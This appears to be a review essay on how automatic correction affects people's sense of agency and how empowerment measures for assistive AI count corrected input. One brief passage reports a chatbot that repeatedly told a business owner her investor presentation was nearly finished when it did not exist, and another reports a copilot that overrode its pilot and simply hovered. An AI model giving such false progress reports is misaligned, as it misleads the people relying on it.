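According to the paper's title, performance matters more to the sense of agency than the association between action and feedback. The argument for this rests partly on a path analysis, a set of regressions drawn as arrows. Arrows run from delay and help to performance, and from all three to the control rating. The number on each arrow is how many standard deviations the variable it points to changes when the variable it starts from rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. The indirect effect of help on the rating is the number on the arrow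 from help to performance multiplied by the number on the arrow from performance to the rating.

| | Direct effect on rating | Indirect effect through performance |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Delay | −0.25 | −0.11 |

In this model, help raised ratings only by improving performance, while delay lowered them mostly directly. If the signs are ignored, the direct effects add up to 0.25 and the indirect effects to 0.24, so the two are nearly equal. The claim that performance matters more comes from an earlier version of the model, where the indirect effects added up to 0.28 and the direct effects to 0.26. That version treated time and key presses as separate measures and fitted the data very badly, with one fit index at 0.43 when the usual minimum is 0.90.

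The simpler version fitted perfectly, but that is no evidence that its arrows point the right way. It has an arrow between every pair of variables except delay and help, which the design of the experiment made unrelated, so it can reproduce any set of correlations the experiment could produce.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish whether better performance caused the higher ratings. They controlled the delay and the help, but not how well each trial went. The dot set off in a random direction, and when it happened to start toward the square, the trial would have been quick and the dot would have seemed easy to control. A student who was concentrating might also have steered better and felt more in control. Either effect would produce a correlation between performance and ratings even if nobody judged their control by their results. The direct effect of zero is also hard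 to interpret, because keys that did nothing might have lowered the ratings while the absence of wild swings raised them by the same amount.

Oishi and colleagues came closer to a causal test by leaving success almost to chance, and their results suggest that success alone can raise ratings. But they describe the effects of success and delay as independent, whereas cue integration predicts that success should matter more when the delay is longer. The word "Success" or "Fail" was on the screen for more than a second just before each rating, which may have made the result hard to ignore at either delay.

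### When people noticed the dead keys

Two years later, Wen, Yamashita and Asama reported a different result with the dot task in *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017). Their two experiments used seven delays, from 0 to 480 milliseconds. After each trial, participants said whether the dot had responded late, then rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt that their key presses had caused it to change direction.

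The first experiment, with 16 people in the analysis, used the same kind of help as before. The program discarded about 32 per cent of presses, and with help, the dot reached the square sooner at every delay of 160 milliseconds or more. This time, ratings with help were significantly lower at delays of 0, 80, 160 and 320 milliseconds, and no different at 240, 400 and 480. More than half the participants noticed that their presses sometimes failed when the dot was heading straight for the square.

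Wen and colleagues suggest that looking for delays drew attention to the link between key and dot. The instructions are a more direct explanation. The experimenters had told participants to give a lower rating if some presses hadn't worked, and a higher one if the dot had responded to every press, even after an obvious delay. Anyone who followed that instruction would have given a lower rating after noticing that a press hadn't worked, however much control they felt. Each press also turned the dot by 20 degrees instead of 10, which may have made a missing turn easier to see.

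The answers about delay are less open to this objection. At 480 milliseconds, people reported a delay less often with help than without. Wen and colleagues treat delay detection as similar to intentional binding, and conclude that doing well makes an action and its effect seem to belong together. If they are right, help may have strengthened the feeling of agency at that delay without raising the judgement of agency. But the evidence is weak, because help made no significant difference to these reports at the other six delays.

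The second experiment removed the goal and let another 16 people steer the dot wherever they liked for 8.3 seconds. In half the trials, the program ignored 32 per cent of their presses at random. In those trials, they rated their control lower at every delay. At delays of up to 320 milliseconds, they also reported lateness more often, perhaps because they mistook some of the missing turns for late ones.

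These experiments don't establish that discarding presses reduces the sense of agency unless it serves a goal. The second experiment had different participants and no target, so people had no success to take credit for. A cleaner comparison would have kept the square and discarded the same share of presses at random.

### When people knew about the help

Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) used the dot task to test the effect of knowing that a computer is helping. Oishi and colleagues write that a message before each trial told participants whether the computer would assist them. Participants still reported more control with assistance. Nakashima and Kumada (2022) write in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* that this gain, like the original one, occurred when the delays were long.

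On Wegner's account, knowing about the program should have reduced the credit people gave themselves. It may have done so, but not enough to cancel the gain in felt control. In the circle game, merely knowing that Bobby, the computer partner, might step in did lower control ratings, perhaps because Bobby replaced the person's action when it intervened, whereas the dot program left people steering. Also, people who are told that help is on aren't told which presses the program discards.

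### How much correction people accept

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the strength of the correction. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar that slid unpredictably from side to side. The program changed the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage:

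displayed error = (1 − level of automation) × actual error

If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 90 pixels off centre, people saw an error of about 60 pixels at 33 per cent automation and 4.5 pixels at 95 per cent. At full automation, the cursor followed the centre whatever they did. At −33 per cent, the program increased the error to about 120 pixels. The program mixed the inputs in the same way as the robot arm, with the level of automation as the robot share, but it mixed positions instead of directions.

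The experimenters didn't tell people about the automation and tried to hide it. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, so nobody saw it start moving before they had moved the joystick. It also disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so they couldn't find out that it could follow the bar without them.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done. Compared with unaided steering, control ratings were higher at 33 per cent automation, not significantly different at 66, 80, 85 or 90 per cent, and lower at 95 per cent, at full automation and at −66 per cent. Ueda and colleagues conclude that automation boosts the sense of agency until it exceeds 90 per cent, but they detected an increase only at 33 per cent.

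Even so, this result is very different from the one with the robot arm, where Collier's participants lost much of their sense of agency between shares of 0.25 and 0.75. In the tracking task, people couldn't see where the joystick alone would have put the cursor. They were also following the same bar as the program, so their hands and the cursor moved in much the same way. Collier's participants could push the stick one way and see the gripper go another.

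Performance ratings stayed high as control ratings fell. At full automation, people thought the tracking had gone very well but felt less responsible for it than when they steered unaided, so they evidently didn't infer control from success alone.

Ueda and colleagues explain the fall by cue integration. They propose that the mismatch between hand and cursor was too unclear to matter at low levels of automation but clear enough to dominate at 95 per cent. They did not separately measure how clear the mismatch was, so their explanation is open to Schreiner and colleagues' objection about adjustable weights. They suggest testing it with a machine whose responses are hard to predict, such as a tanker that turns slowly. People should then tolerate even more automation before their sense of agency falls.

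### Correcting only what people see

Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, corrected only what people saw of their movements. Fifteen people wearing a virtual-reality headset traced a circle 30 centimetres across with their right hand, taking about four seconds per lap. A ball showed where the hand was and turned from green to red when it touched the circle. In half the trials, the ball appeared halfway between the hand and the nearest point on the circle, so a hand four centimetres off the line looked only two centimetres off. The experimenters also delayed the ball by 600 milliseconds in half the trials.

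People rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt that their hand movements controlled the ball. The correction raised the ratings, and the increase did not depend significantly on the delay (p = 0.080). But the correction also made their hands stray further from the circle they were tracing, presumably because the display hid half of each error.

Fourteen of them returned about five months later and followed a moving target around a figure of eight, sometimes with a one-kilogram weight on the wrist. The weight lowered their ratings, and showing the hand halfway to the target raised them again. But the weight did not measurably affect accuracy, so it is a poor substitute for a motor disability. Aoyagi and colleagues acknowledge that much stronger impairments may give different results.

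They attribute the gain to a smaller prediction error, which they measure as the distance between the ball and where it should have been. This assumes that people expect their hand to be exactly where they want it. Under that assumption, moving the ball halfway to the goal reduces the prediction error by definition. The experiments don't test the assumption, because a theory based on goals or success predicts the same ratings. In the circle task, the corrected ball would also have touched the line more often and turned red, which showed people that they were doing well.

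*The influence of task performance and sense of agency on self-efficacy*, by Wen, Aoyagi and colleagues, describes a related experiment on people's beliefs about their own ability. Eighteen people raised their right arm as high as they could against a rubber band while watching a virtual hand. The band lowered their ratings of control over the virtual hand. When the virtual hand appeared at one and a half times the real height, the ratings returned to about the same level as without the band.

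The participants then used their left hand to show how high they thought they could raise their right under the same conditions. They pointed higher after the exaggerated display, although the right hand had reached about the same height with and without it. In a path analysis, the exaggeration affected these estimates only through the control ratings. As in the dot task analysis, the experimenters didn't directly manipulate people's sense of agency, which weakens the result.

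### Credit for an automatic stop

People may report a good deal of control even when their action doesn't affect the result. In each of Nakashima and Kumada's three experiments, 24 people pressed a key to brake a circle sliding across a screen, trying to stop it inside a square. In the first two experiments, 86 per cent of trials were automatic, meaning that the circle stopped near the square no matter when they pressed the key. Participants knew this would often happen. On half of the automatic trials in the main condition, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

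| | Automatic, no flash | Automatic, flash at key press | Key really worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.82 | 6.08 | 6.80 |
| Second experiment | 5.07 | 5.51 | 6.47 |

A flash at a random moment lowered the rating, but a white square that appeared above the circle at the key press had no significant effect. The circle stopped about equally close to the goal with and without a flash, so better performance can't explain the difference in ratings. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that when the circle responded to the key, people were less inclined to credit the system with stopping it.

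The flash added less than half a point. More notably, people rated their control at 5 to 6 out of 10 for stops they had no influence over, only 1 to 1.4 points below their ratings for stops they had really caused. In the third experiment, the key always worked and participants knew it. The flash no longer made a difference, and without it the ratings fell from 6.44 to 4.11 as the delay rose from 100 to 500 milliseconds. People who really stopped the circle, but with a half-second delay, thus reported less control than other people who hadn't stopped it. Participants in the third experiment may have used the scale differently because they expected to be in charge, so the comparison between experiments is only suggestive.

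These automatic stops suggest another possible reason for the high ratings in the dot task, although they didn't correct anyone's command. Even with the longest delay, the dot still responded to about half of the presses, and seeing those responses may have helped people feel that they were steering.

### Auto-correction compared with delay

Ueda's recent conference presentation in *Social modulation of sense of responsibility and subjective time experience* describes two experiments in which people traced a circle with a trackpad while the cursor was either automatically corrected or delayed. People drew faster and more accurately with the correction and reported more control, both when they worked alone and when they observed another agent.

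The comparison doesn't show that correction raised the sense of agency. Delays reliably lower control ratings, so a cursor with neither correction nor delay might have scored at least as high as the corrected one. Responsibility ratings were highest when the two agents used the same system and lowest when they used different ones, while control ratings did not depend on this. Time perception also didn't match the control ratings. Time seemed compressed in the social conditions with the delayed cursor, which people felt less able to control.

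### Why the designs may disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets the screen tasks beside the robot arm and the two main binding experiments.

| Study and result | Was the correction noticed? | How large was it? | Did it serve the person's goal? | How reliable was the link from command to effect? | What did people rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2015: control ratings rose at long delays | One person saw the pattern | 31.5–50.4% of presses discarded | Yes | Delay of 100–700 ms | Whether the dot was under their control |
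| Wen and colleagues, 2017, with a target: ratings fell at most short delays | By more than half | About 32% of presses discarded | Yes | Delay of 0–480 ms | Whether their presses caused the turns |
| Wen and colleagues, 2017, no target: ratings fell at all delays | Apparently | 32% of presses discarded at random | There was no set goal | Delay of 0–480 ms, with random failures | Whether their presses caused the turns |
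| Ueda and colleagues: ratings rose at 33%, fell at 95% and above | Not told; experimenters hid the start | 33–100% of the error removed | Yes, except at negative levels | No added delay, but no view of the uncorrected cursor | Whether the cursor was under their control |
| Aoyagi and colleagues: ratings rose | Probably not | Half of the visible error removed | It improved the picture, not the movement | Delay of 0 or 600 ms, or a weight on the wrist | Whether their hand controlled the ball |
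| Collier and colleagues: ratings fell | They knew of it and could often compare its strength | Robot share of 0–1 | Yes | Joystick and arm could visibly disagree | Obedience, control, intention and causation |
| Coyle and colleagues: binding weakened from mild to medium help | Probably | Mild to high pull on the pointer | Yes | No added lag in the pointer | Nothing; they estimated intervals |
| Endo and colleagues: no clear change from unaided movement | They could feel the push | Up to 10 newtons | Only in some blocks | Cursor lag of 300–700 ms | Four statements, including control of the cursor |

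Experiments have tested most directly whether people feel more control when a correction serves their goal. When Ueda and colleagues compared help and hindrance of the same size, people reported more control with help at both 33 and 66 per cent. The results from Takechi's robot arm and the 2021 study of automatic braking are consistent with this. These results do not show that helpful correction is better than no correction, which is a separate comparison.

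Researchers have also varied the size of the correction within single experiments. In both the tracking task and the robot arm experiment, people's sense of agency fell when the machine took over completely. The results differ on how much correction people accept before that point, and the reasons for the difference are conjecture because no single experiment has combined the two set-ups.

In the original dot task, correction raised ratings only at the longer delays between command and effect, but in the virtual-reality task, the gain didn't clearly depend on the delay. People also do worse without help when the delay is longer. An experimenter could separate the effect of the delay from that of poor performance by making the task harder at the short delay, for instance with a smaller square, until unaided performance was equally poor at both delays.

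It is still largely a guess that noticing the correction explains the losses. Inoue's participants knew when the help was on and still reported more control, but the people who didn't know were in other studies. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) provides tentative evidence from a device that helped users recover a slipping grasp. The help lowered agency ratings, but by less when it arrived about as fast as the users' own reactions. A few people didn't notice help with that timing, and they reported high agency. Not noticing the help may have made them feel in control, but the reverse is also possible.

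No experiment in the table tested whether the wording of the question matters by asking people different questions about the same correction. The change between the two dot studies suggests that it might, but the instructions, the delays and the turning angle changed as well. An easy test would be to ask half the participants whether the dot was under their control and the other half whether it obeyed every press.

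Another test could examine why the tracking results differ from those with the robot arm. In the tracking task, the experimenters could add a faint second cursor showing where the joystick alone would have put the first. If people lose their sense of agency because they see a machine depart from their command, their ratings at 66 per cent automation should fall below those for unaided steering once the second cursor is visible.

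## How empowerment estimates treat corrected input

Empowerment concerns how much people can bring about, while control ratings and timing judgements concern what they experience. Whether a given corrector raises or lowers a person's empowerment depends on what an engineer counts as the person's action, so empowerment is a less straightforward measure of actual control than it seems.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

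Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, borrowed the measure from the theory of communication. An engineer who wants to know how much a telephone line can carry asks how much the received signal can reveal about the signal sent. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as the signal sent, its later sensor readings as the signal received, and the world in between as the line:

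empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is the agent's sensor reading after the sequence ends. H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about that reading, in bits, for someone who doesn't know what the agent did. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. The difference, I(A; S), is the mutual information between actions and readings. It depends partly on p(a), how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, and its maximum over every possible p(a) is the capacity of the channel.

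Someone with a switch that reliably turns a lamp on and off has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If the switch chose reliably among four colours, they would have 2 bits, and if it did nothing, they would have none. A person who always leaves the lamp off still has 1 bit, because capacity depends on what they could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that p(a), the probability distribution over actions that achieves this capacity, is a device for calculating empowerment, and that even an agent seeking empowerment doesn't choose its actions from it.

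The original definition of empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, the firing adds nothing to their empowerment. But a person can perceive an effect without experiencing it as their own. Someone who sees the lamp change and thinks a timer did it still has the full bit of empowerment. Most later work on assistance replaces the person's sensor readings with the state of the world, so the person no longer has to perceive the effect at all.

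### Machines trained to empower people

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as something organisms might seek for themselves. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues trained machines to increase the empowerment of the people they were helping. The advantage is that the machine doesn't have to guess the person's goal. In their illustration, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place, so the robot opens just two doors and lets the person choose.

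The main test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played with a copilot program that could replace their commands but wasn't given the location of the landing site. One version of the copilot learned only from the game's rewards, and the other also received a bonus for empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have taken too long, so the program simulated ten random flights from each position and used the variance of their final positions instead.

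Variance approximates H(S), the spread of possible results, but leaves out H(S | A), the spread that remains once the action is known. A gusty wind would therefore raise the estimate even though the pilot had gained no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

People landed successfully on 33 per cent of flights with the empowerment copilot and 17 per cent with the other copilot. They also agreed more that they had enough control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of questions. When people rated whether the copilot often overrode useful commands, the average was above the midpoint for both copilots. The study compared only the two copilots, so it can't show whether either one made people feel more or less in control than flying alone.

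Du and colleagues also used simulated pilots, one of which gave a wrong command 30 per cent of the time, much like a person with an unsteady hand. That pilot landed 11.6 per cent of the time alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot.

The bonus probably did not measure the pilot's own influence. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's and copilot's empowerment were linked because both steered the same craft. The bonus rewarded positions from which the lander could still go in many directions, whoever was steering it. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and just hovered.

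Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, came closest to including the person's experience. They wanted an interface to learn the meaning of a person's raw signals, such as hand gestures in front of a webcam. They pointed out that shuffling a keyboard's keys makes it much harder to use without reducing the information that passes from key to letter. They assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, so they added a second term, the information that passes from the current state of the world to the person's command. That term falls when people respond erratically to the same situation. It is a stand-in for how natural an interface feels, which isn't the same as feeling in control, and a tremor would lower it however natural the interface was.

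*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) drops the maximum from the empowerment formula. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states of the world, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. This is easier to estimate from recorded behaviour, but it depends on habit, so someone who always leaves the lamp off has zero effective empowerment over it.

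Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average level of success at people's goals. One assumption is that those goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which is rarely true of a person with habits. Their assistant has to observe the person's actions, and they tested it only with simulated people. They acknowledge that maximising empowerment can work against what someone wants. For example, a couple who have a child lose many of their options for holidays, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

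### Newer objectives

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied these objectives to language models and to bystanders, and some of it no longer maximises information. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant on an approximation of effective empowerment. The person accepts or rejects a suggestion and then types the next piece of text. Text that a language model can easily predict would carry little information if the person typed it, so the assistant learns to supply that text and stop where the person's next choice is hard to predict. Unpredictability only sets an upper limit on effective empowerment, because a surprising choice may make no difference later.

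In a study of 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an ordinary model whose suggestions were cut off at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). The published results cover enjoyment and the relevance of the suggestions, but not how much control people felt.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used the measure to detect harm. In simulated grid worlds, they trained an assistant to help one user and checked what happened to a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the set-up. The bystander can lose empowerment without any place becoming unreachable. If they end up in the same spot whatever they do, their actions no longer carry information about the result.

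Yang and colleagues explain effective empowerment with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They say the person with the key has more effective empowerment, even if the key stays unused. This is true of capacity, but their formula for effective empowerment uses people's actual behaviour, so a key that nobody ever uses adds nothing to the result.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and again in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), moved further from the original. They object that capacity has no clear connection with achieving goals and takes no account of human error. Their robot has a model of how people behave when they pursue each of many possible goals, including their mistakes and their expectations. From this it calculates:

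power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of success)^ζ

The chance of success is lower if the goal takes longer to reach. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable success at a few goals over unreliable success at many. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. They show that if a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and delay does little harm, such a robot would ask them to confirm once before it acted. A robot that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask, because capacity is calculated as if people could choose their actions perfectly.

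*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the information passing from a person's goal to the outcome can't exceed the information from their actions to the outcome, which in turn can't exceed their empowerment. The gaps can be large. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. If a robot lets them flip seven switches unrelated to those goals, their empowerment is 9 bits, but they can achieve none of the goals. They can achieve all four if the robot lets them pursue the goals instead, although their empowerment is then only 3.7 bits.

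The definitions of the person's action differ, but none of these works includes a term for whether people experience the result as their own:

| Work | The person's action | What the score measures | Reference to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues | A sequence of freely chosen actions | The most information that can reach the agent's own sensors | The agent must be able to perceive the effect |
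| Du and colleagues, landing game | Thruster commands, shared with the copilot | The spread of final positions | None in the score; a survey asked about control |
| Reddy and colleagues | The raw command signal | Information between the command and the change of state | Indirect, through how noisy the commands are |
| Myers and colleagues | The action actually taken at each moment | Information about later states | None |
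| Ellis and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting, then typing | How unpredictable the next text is | None in the score; a survey asked about enjoyment |
| Yang and colleagues | A sequence of moves on a grid | Information about the state some steps later | None |
| Heitzig and Potham | What a model predicts the person would do for each goal | The chance of achieving many possible goals | Beliefs count if they affect success |
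| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | A sequence of actions in pursuit of a goal | How goal information, action information and capacity relate | None |

### A hand that lands on the wrong target

An invented example shows how these measures treat correction. A person moves a cursor to one of two targets. They want target A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, but their unsteady hand lands on the wrong target 30 per cent of the time, whichever one they want. One corrector uses the hand's whole path and picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. A second always picks A because the person usually wants it.

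The person's aim can serve as the input to the channel. If they aimed at both targets equally often, the outcome would be A half the time and B half the time, so its entropy would be 1 bit. Without correction, someone who knew the aim would still be uncertain about the outcome by:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

The information from aim to outcome is therefore 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits. With the path-reading corrector, the remaining uncertainty is:

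−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

This leaves 0.71 bits. With the habit corrector, the outcome is always A, so its entropy is zero and it carries no information about the aim.

These figures are capacities, which assume that the person aims at each target equally often, because errors are equally likely for both. The person actually wants A in 90 per cent of trials, so the outcome reveals less about their aim. Without correction, the outcome is A in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of trials. This gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, and subtracting the 0.88 bits due to errors leaves 0.04. With the path-reading corrector, the outcome is A in 86 per cent of trials, which gives 0.58 − 0.29, or 0.30 bits when calculated from unrounded values. Even a perfect corrector could reach only 0.47 bits at these proportions.

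| | Success when they want A | Success when they want B | Overall success | Bits from aim to outcome, maximum | Bits from aim to outcome, actual aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Path-reading corrector | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Habit corrector | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The person succeeds much more often with the habit corrector than with no correction, but has no say in the outcome. They get A because they usually want A, and on the days they want B they can do nothing about it. The coding assistant also relies on what people usually do, but the programmer can reject its guess.

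Information does not measure whether people get the target they want. A machine that read the path equally well, but always chose the target other than the one it inferred, would succeed 5 per cent of the time and still score 0.71 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the same problem with a scrambled interface, in which the outcome reveals the person's goal as well as it did before the scrambling but never meets it.

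Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids that mistake because it counts success. With an exponent of 2 and no allowance for delay, the squared chances of success add up to 0.98 without correction, 1.81 with the path-reading corrector and 1 with the habit corrector. These sums give scores of −0.03, 0.85 and 0 bits. Surprisingly, the habit corrector scores slightly higher than no correction, because certain success at one goal outweighs a 70 per cent chance of success at each of two. An exponent of 1 would reverse that order, but Heitzig and Potham's conditions exclude it.

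### What a corrector can add

The habit corrector is the best design for maximising success when the machine's only information is where the hand landed. The hand lands on B in 34 of every 100 trials, and in 27 of those 34 the person wanted A and missed. Even when the hand lands on B, there is therefore a 79 per cent chance that the person wanted A, so the machine should pick A every time.

Such a machine can improve success but can't add information about the aim. The aim affects the outcome only through the landing point:

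aim → landing point → outcome

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, applies to any chain of this kind:

I(aim; outcome) ≤ I(aim; landing point)

The right-hand side is 0.12 bits when the aims are equally likely and 0.04 bits when they occur in the person's actual proportions. No way of processing the landing point can exceed these limits. Knowing the person's habits doesn't help, because habits indicate only which target they usually want, not which one they want this time.

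The path-reading corrector reaches 0.71 bits without breaking the rule because it uses the hand's whole path, which can carry more information about the aim than the endpoint alone. For example, the hand might head clearly toward B at first and swerve only at the end. The limit is then set by how much information the whole path contains about the aim, which must be at least 0.71 bits for the corrector to work as described. The brain-controlled arm that Downey and colleagues tested used this kind of evidence to infer from a man's steering which cube he wanted.

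This simple form of the inequality applies only to a one-way chain. In most real tasks, people watch the cursor and adjust, so their later actions depend on earlier results as well as on their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the ordinary inequality can then fail. They instead use directed information, which counts only the information that passes forward from actions to later states, and show that the goal still can't contribute more than the actions do.

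### Where the person's action begins

The formal definition of empowerment uses actions, not aims, and an engineer could reasonably treat the point where the hand lands as the action in this task. Without correction, the landing point completely determines the outcome, so the capacity is 1 bit. Measured from the aim, the capacity is only 0.12 bits for the same unsteady person using the same cursor.

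If each aim is equally likely, 0.12 of the 1 bit reflects what the person wanted and 0.88 reflects random error from hand tremor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the 0.88 bits "goal-blind influence". A measure that starts at the landing point counts the full bit as the person's influence.

The path-reading corrector removes much of this error, so the measure falls. Suppose that the aims are equally likely and that, for a given aim, the hand's errors and the corrector's errors are independent. The landing point and the outcome then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

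0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

If the landing point and the outcome agree 68 per cent of the time, knowing the landing point leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the information from landing point to outcome drops from 1 bit to about 0.10. Even that may overstate the landing point's influence, since the two agree mostly because both follow the person's aim. If somebody jogged the person's elbow at the last moment, the corrector might ignore the new landing point.

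An empowerment estimate could also treat the hand's whole path as the action. If the path-reading corrector always responds to the same path in the same way, and each target has paths that reliably lead to it, the capacity is 1 bit with or without the corrector.

| Where the action begins | No correction | Path-reading corrector | Habit corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | 0.12 bits | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |
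| The whole path of the hand | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The landing point | 1 bit | 0.10 bits | 0 bits |

The path-reading corrector therefore adds control, leaves it unchanged or removes most of it, depending on the starting point. Only the habit corrector scores the same in every row.

This matters for machines that learn from recorded commands. Reddy and colleagues' score has a term that penalises noise, but it doesn't solve the problem, because noise that reaches the screen raises the other term by the same amount and the two effects cancel in the sum. If the recorded command were the landing point, and everything looked the same at the start of each trial, correction would also lower their score from 1 bit to 0.10, and the interface would learn to leave the errors in. By Yang and colleagues' test, the corrector would likewise count as disempowering the person if uncorrected steering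 were the reference.

Of the three starting points, the person's aim best fits the idea of control in fact when the input is imprecise. Capacity assumes that the person can choose any input at will, but a person with a tremor can't choose where their hand lands. However, no machine can record an aim directly. An experimenter can assign one, as in Downey's cube task, but in everyday use the machine has to infer it from the same imprecise commands.

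### One score for two experiences

An empowerment estimate that starts from the person's aim still leaves out how the correction feels. Two correctors could always select the same target from the hand's path, and so both succeed 95 per cent of the time, but move the cursor differently. The first gradually bends the cursor's course while the hand is moving, and the person doesn't notice. The second lets the cursor follow the hand to its landing point and then, if it has selected the other target, drags the cursor across the screen to it. On average, it does this in 32 of every 100 trials, turning a miss into a hit in 28.5 and a hit into a miss in 3.5.

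Both correctors score 0.71 bits, because capacity depends only on how likely each outcome is for each aim, and those probabilities are the same for both. The score is also the same whether it is calculated from the whole path or from the landing point. People would probably report less control with the second corrector, as Collier's participants did when they could watch the robot arm depart from their commands.

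Counting everything the person sees, which Klyubin and colleagues allow, would separate the two correctors but favour the wrong one. The second corrector's visible drag shows the person where their hand had landed as well as which target the machine chose. If the first corrector's path reveals only the final target, its estimate stays at 0.71 bits measured from the aim and 0.10 bits measured from the landing point, while the second's rises to 0.74 bits and 1 bit. The formula counts this as more influence because visibly overruling someone makes the effects of their commands easier to tell apart.

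Heitzig and Potham's approach could separate the two correctors if people behaved differently with them. Someone who kept seeing the cursor dragged away might stop aiming carefully, which would give the machine less information to work from and lower their chance of success. If their behaviour stayed the same, their empowerment score would too, even if they felt little control.

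## Whether control that a person does not feel should count

Ignoring how a correction feels is a flaw in an empowerment score only if the score should reflect how people experience their control. People may not feel in control because they do not know that they have control, or they may know that they have it and still not feel that they are doing anything.

### Control, belief and experience

Believed control is how much people think outcomes depend on them. It is easy to confuse with actual control and with the sense of agency in the moment. People use it to make plans, and researchers can test it by asking people what they expect to be able to do or by watching which tasks they attempt.

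A person can have more control than they believe they have. Suppose the person with the unsteady hand in the two-target example gets the path-reading corrector, but nobody tells them. They may keep avoiding a small "Send" button because it sits beside "Delete". They could now usually press the right button, but they can't plan on doing so because they don't know about the corrector.

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, describe a case of the opposite error, in which a person relied on control that she didn't have. A business owner they call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting there was no presentation, and she had to make it herself.

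People can also feel that they made a movement they could not have prevented. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked 12 people to tap a touchscreen as soon as a target appeared, while an electric current bent their finger at varying times. They rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The average rating was 5.13 when the current made them up to 80 milliseconds faster than usual. One participant had not noticed being moved on the trials they rated 7, although the current had often acted first.

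Everyone in that task wanted to tap, so it didn't test whether they could have held back. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, had 12 people tap for a green light and keep still for a red one. When the current came at a fixed time, chosen by Kasahara's method, people responded correctly on 50.4 per cent of trials. Half the lights were red, so always tapping would have scored about the same. What people intended made almost no difference to what their finger did. This time the ratings reflected the lack of control, averaging 1.5 out of 7 on the red trials, because the current made people tap when they intended to keep still.

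A taxi passenger can choose the destination and change it on the way. They know this, but they don't feel that they are driving.

### The case for counting unfelt control

A lift takes a wheelchair user to the third floor whether or not they feel they are doing the lifting, so a measure of what they can bring about should include reaching that floor.

People also rely on help that they no longer notice. Few drivers think about power steering once they are used to the car, but they still plan to park in spaces that would be hard to get into without it. If an engineer left all such help out of the estimate, it would describe a person without their usual tools.

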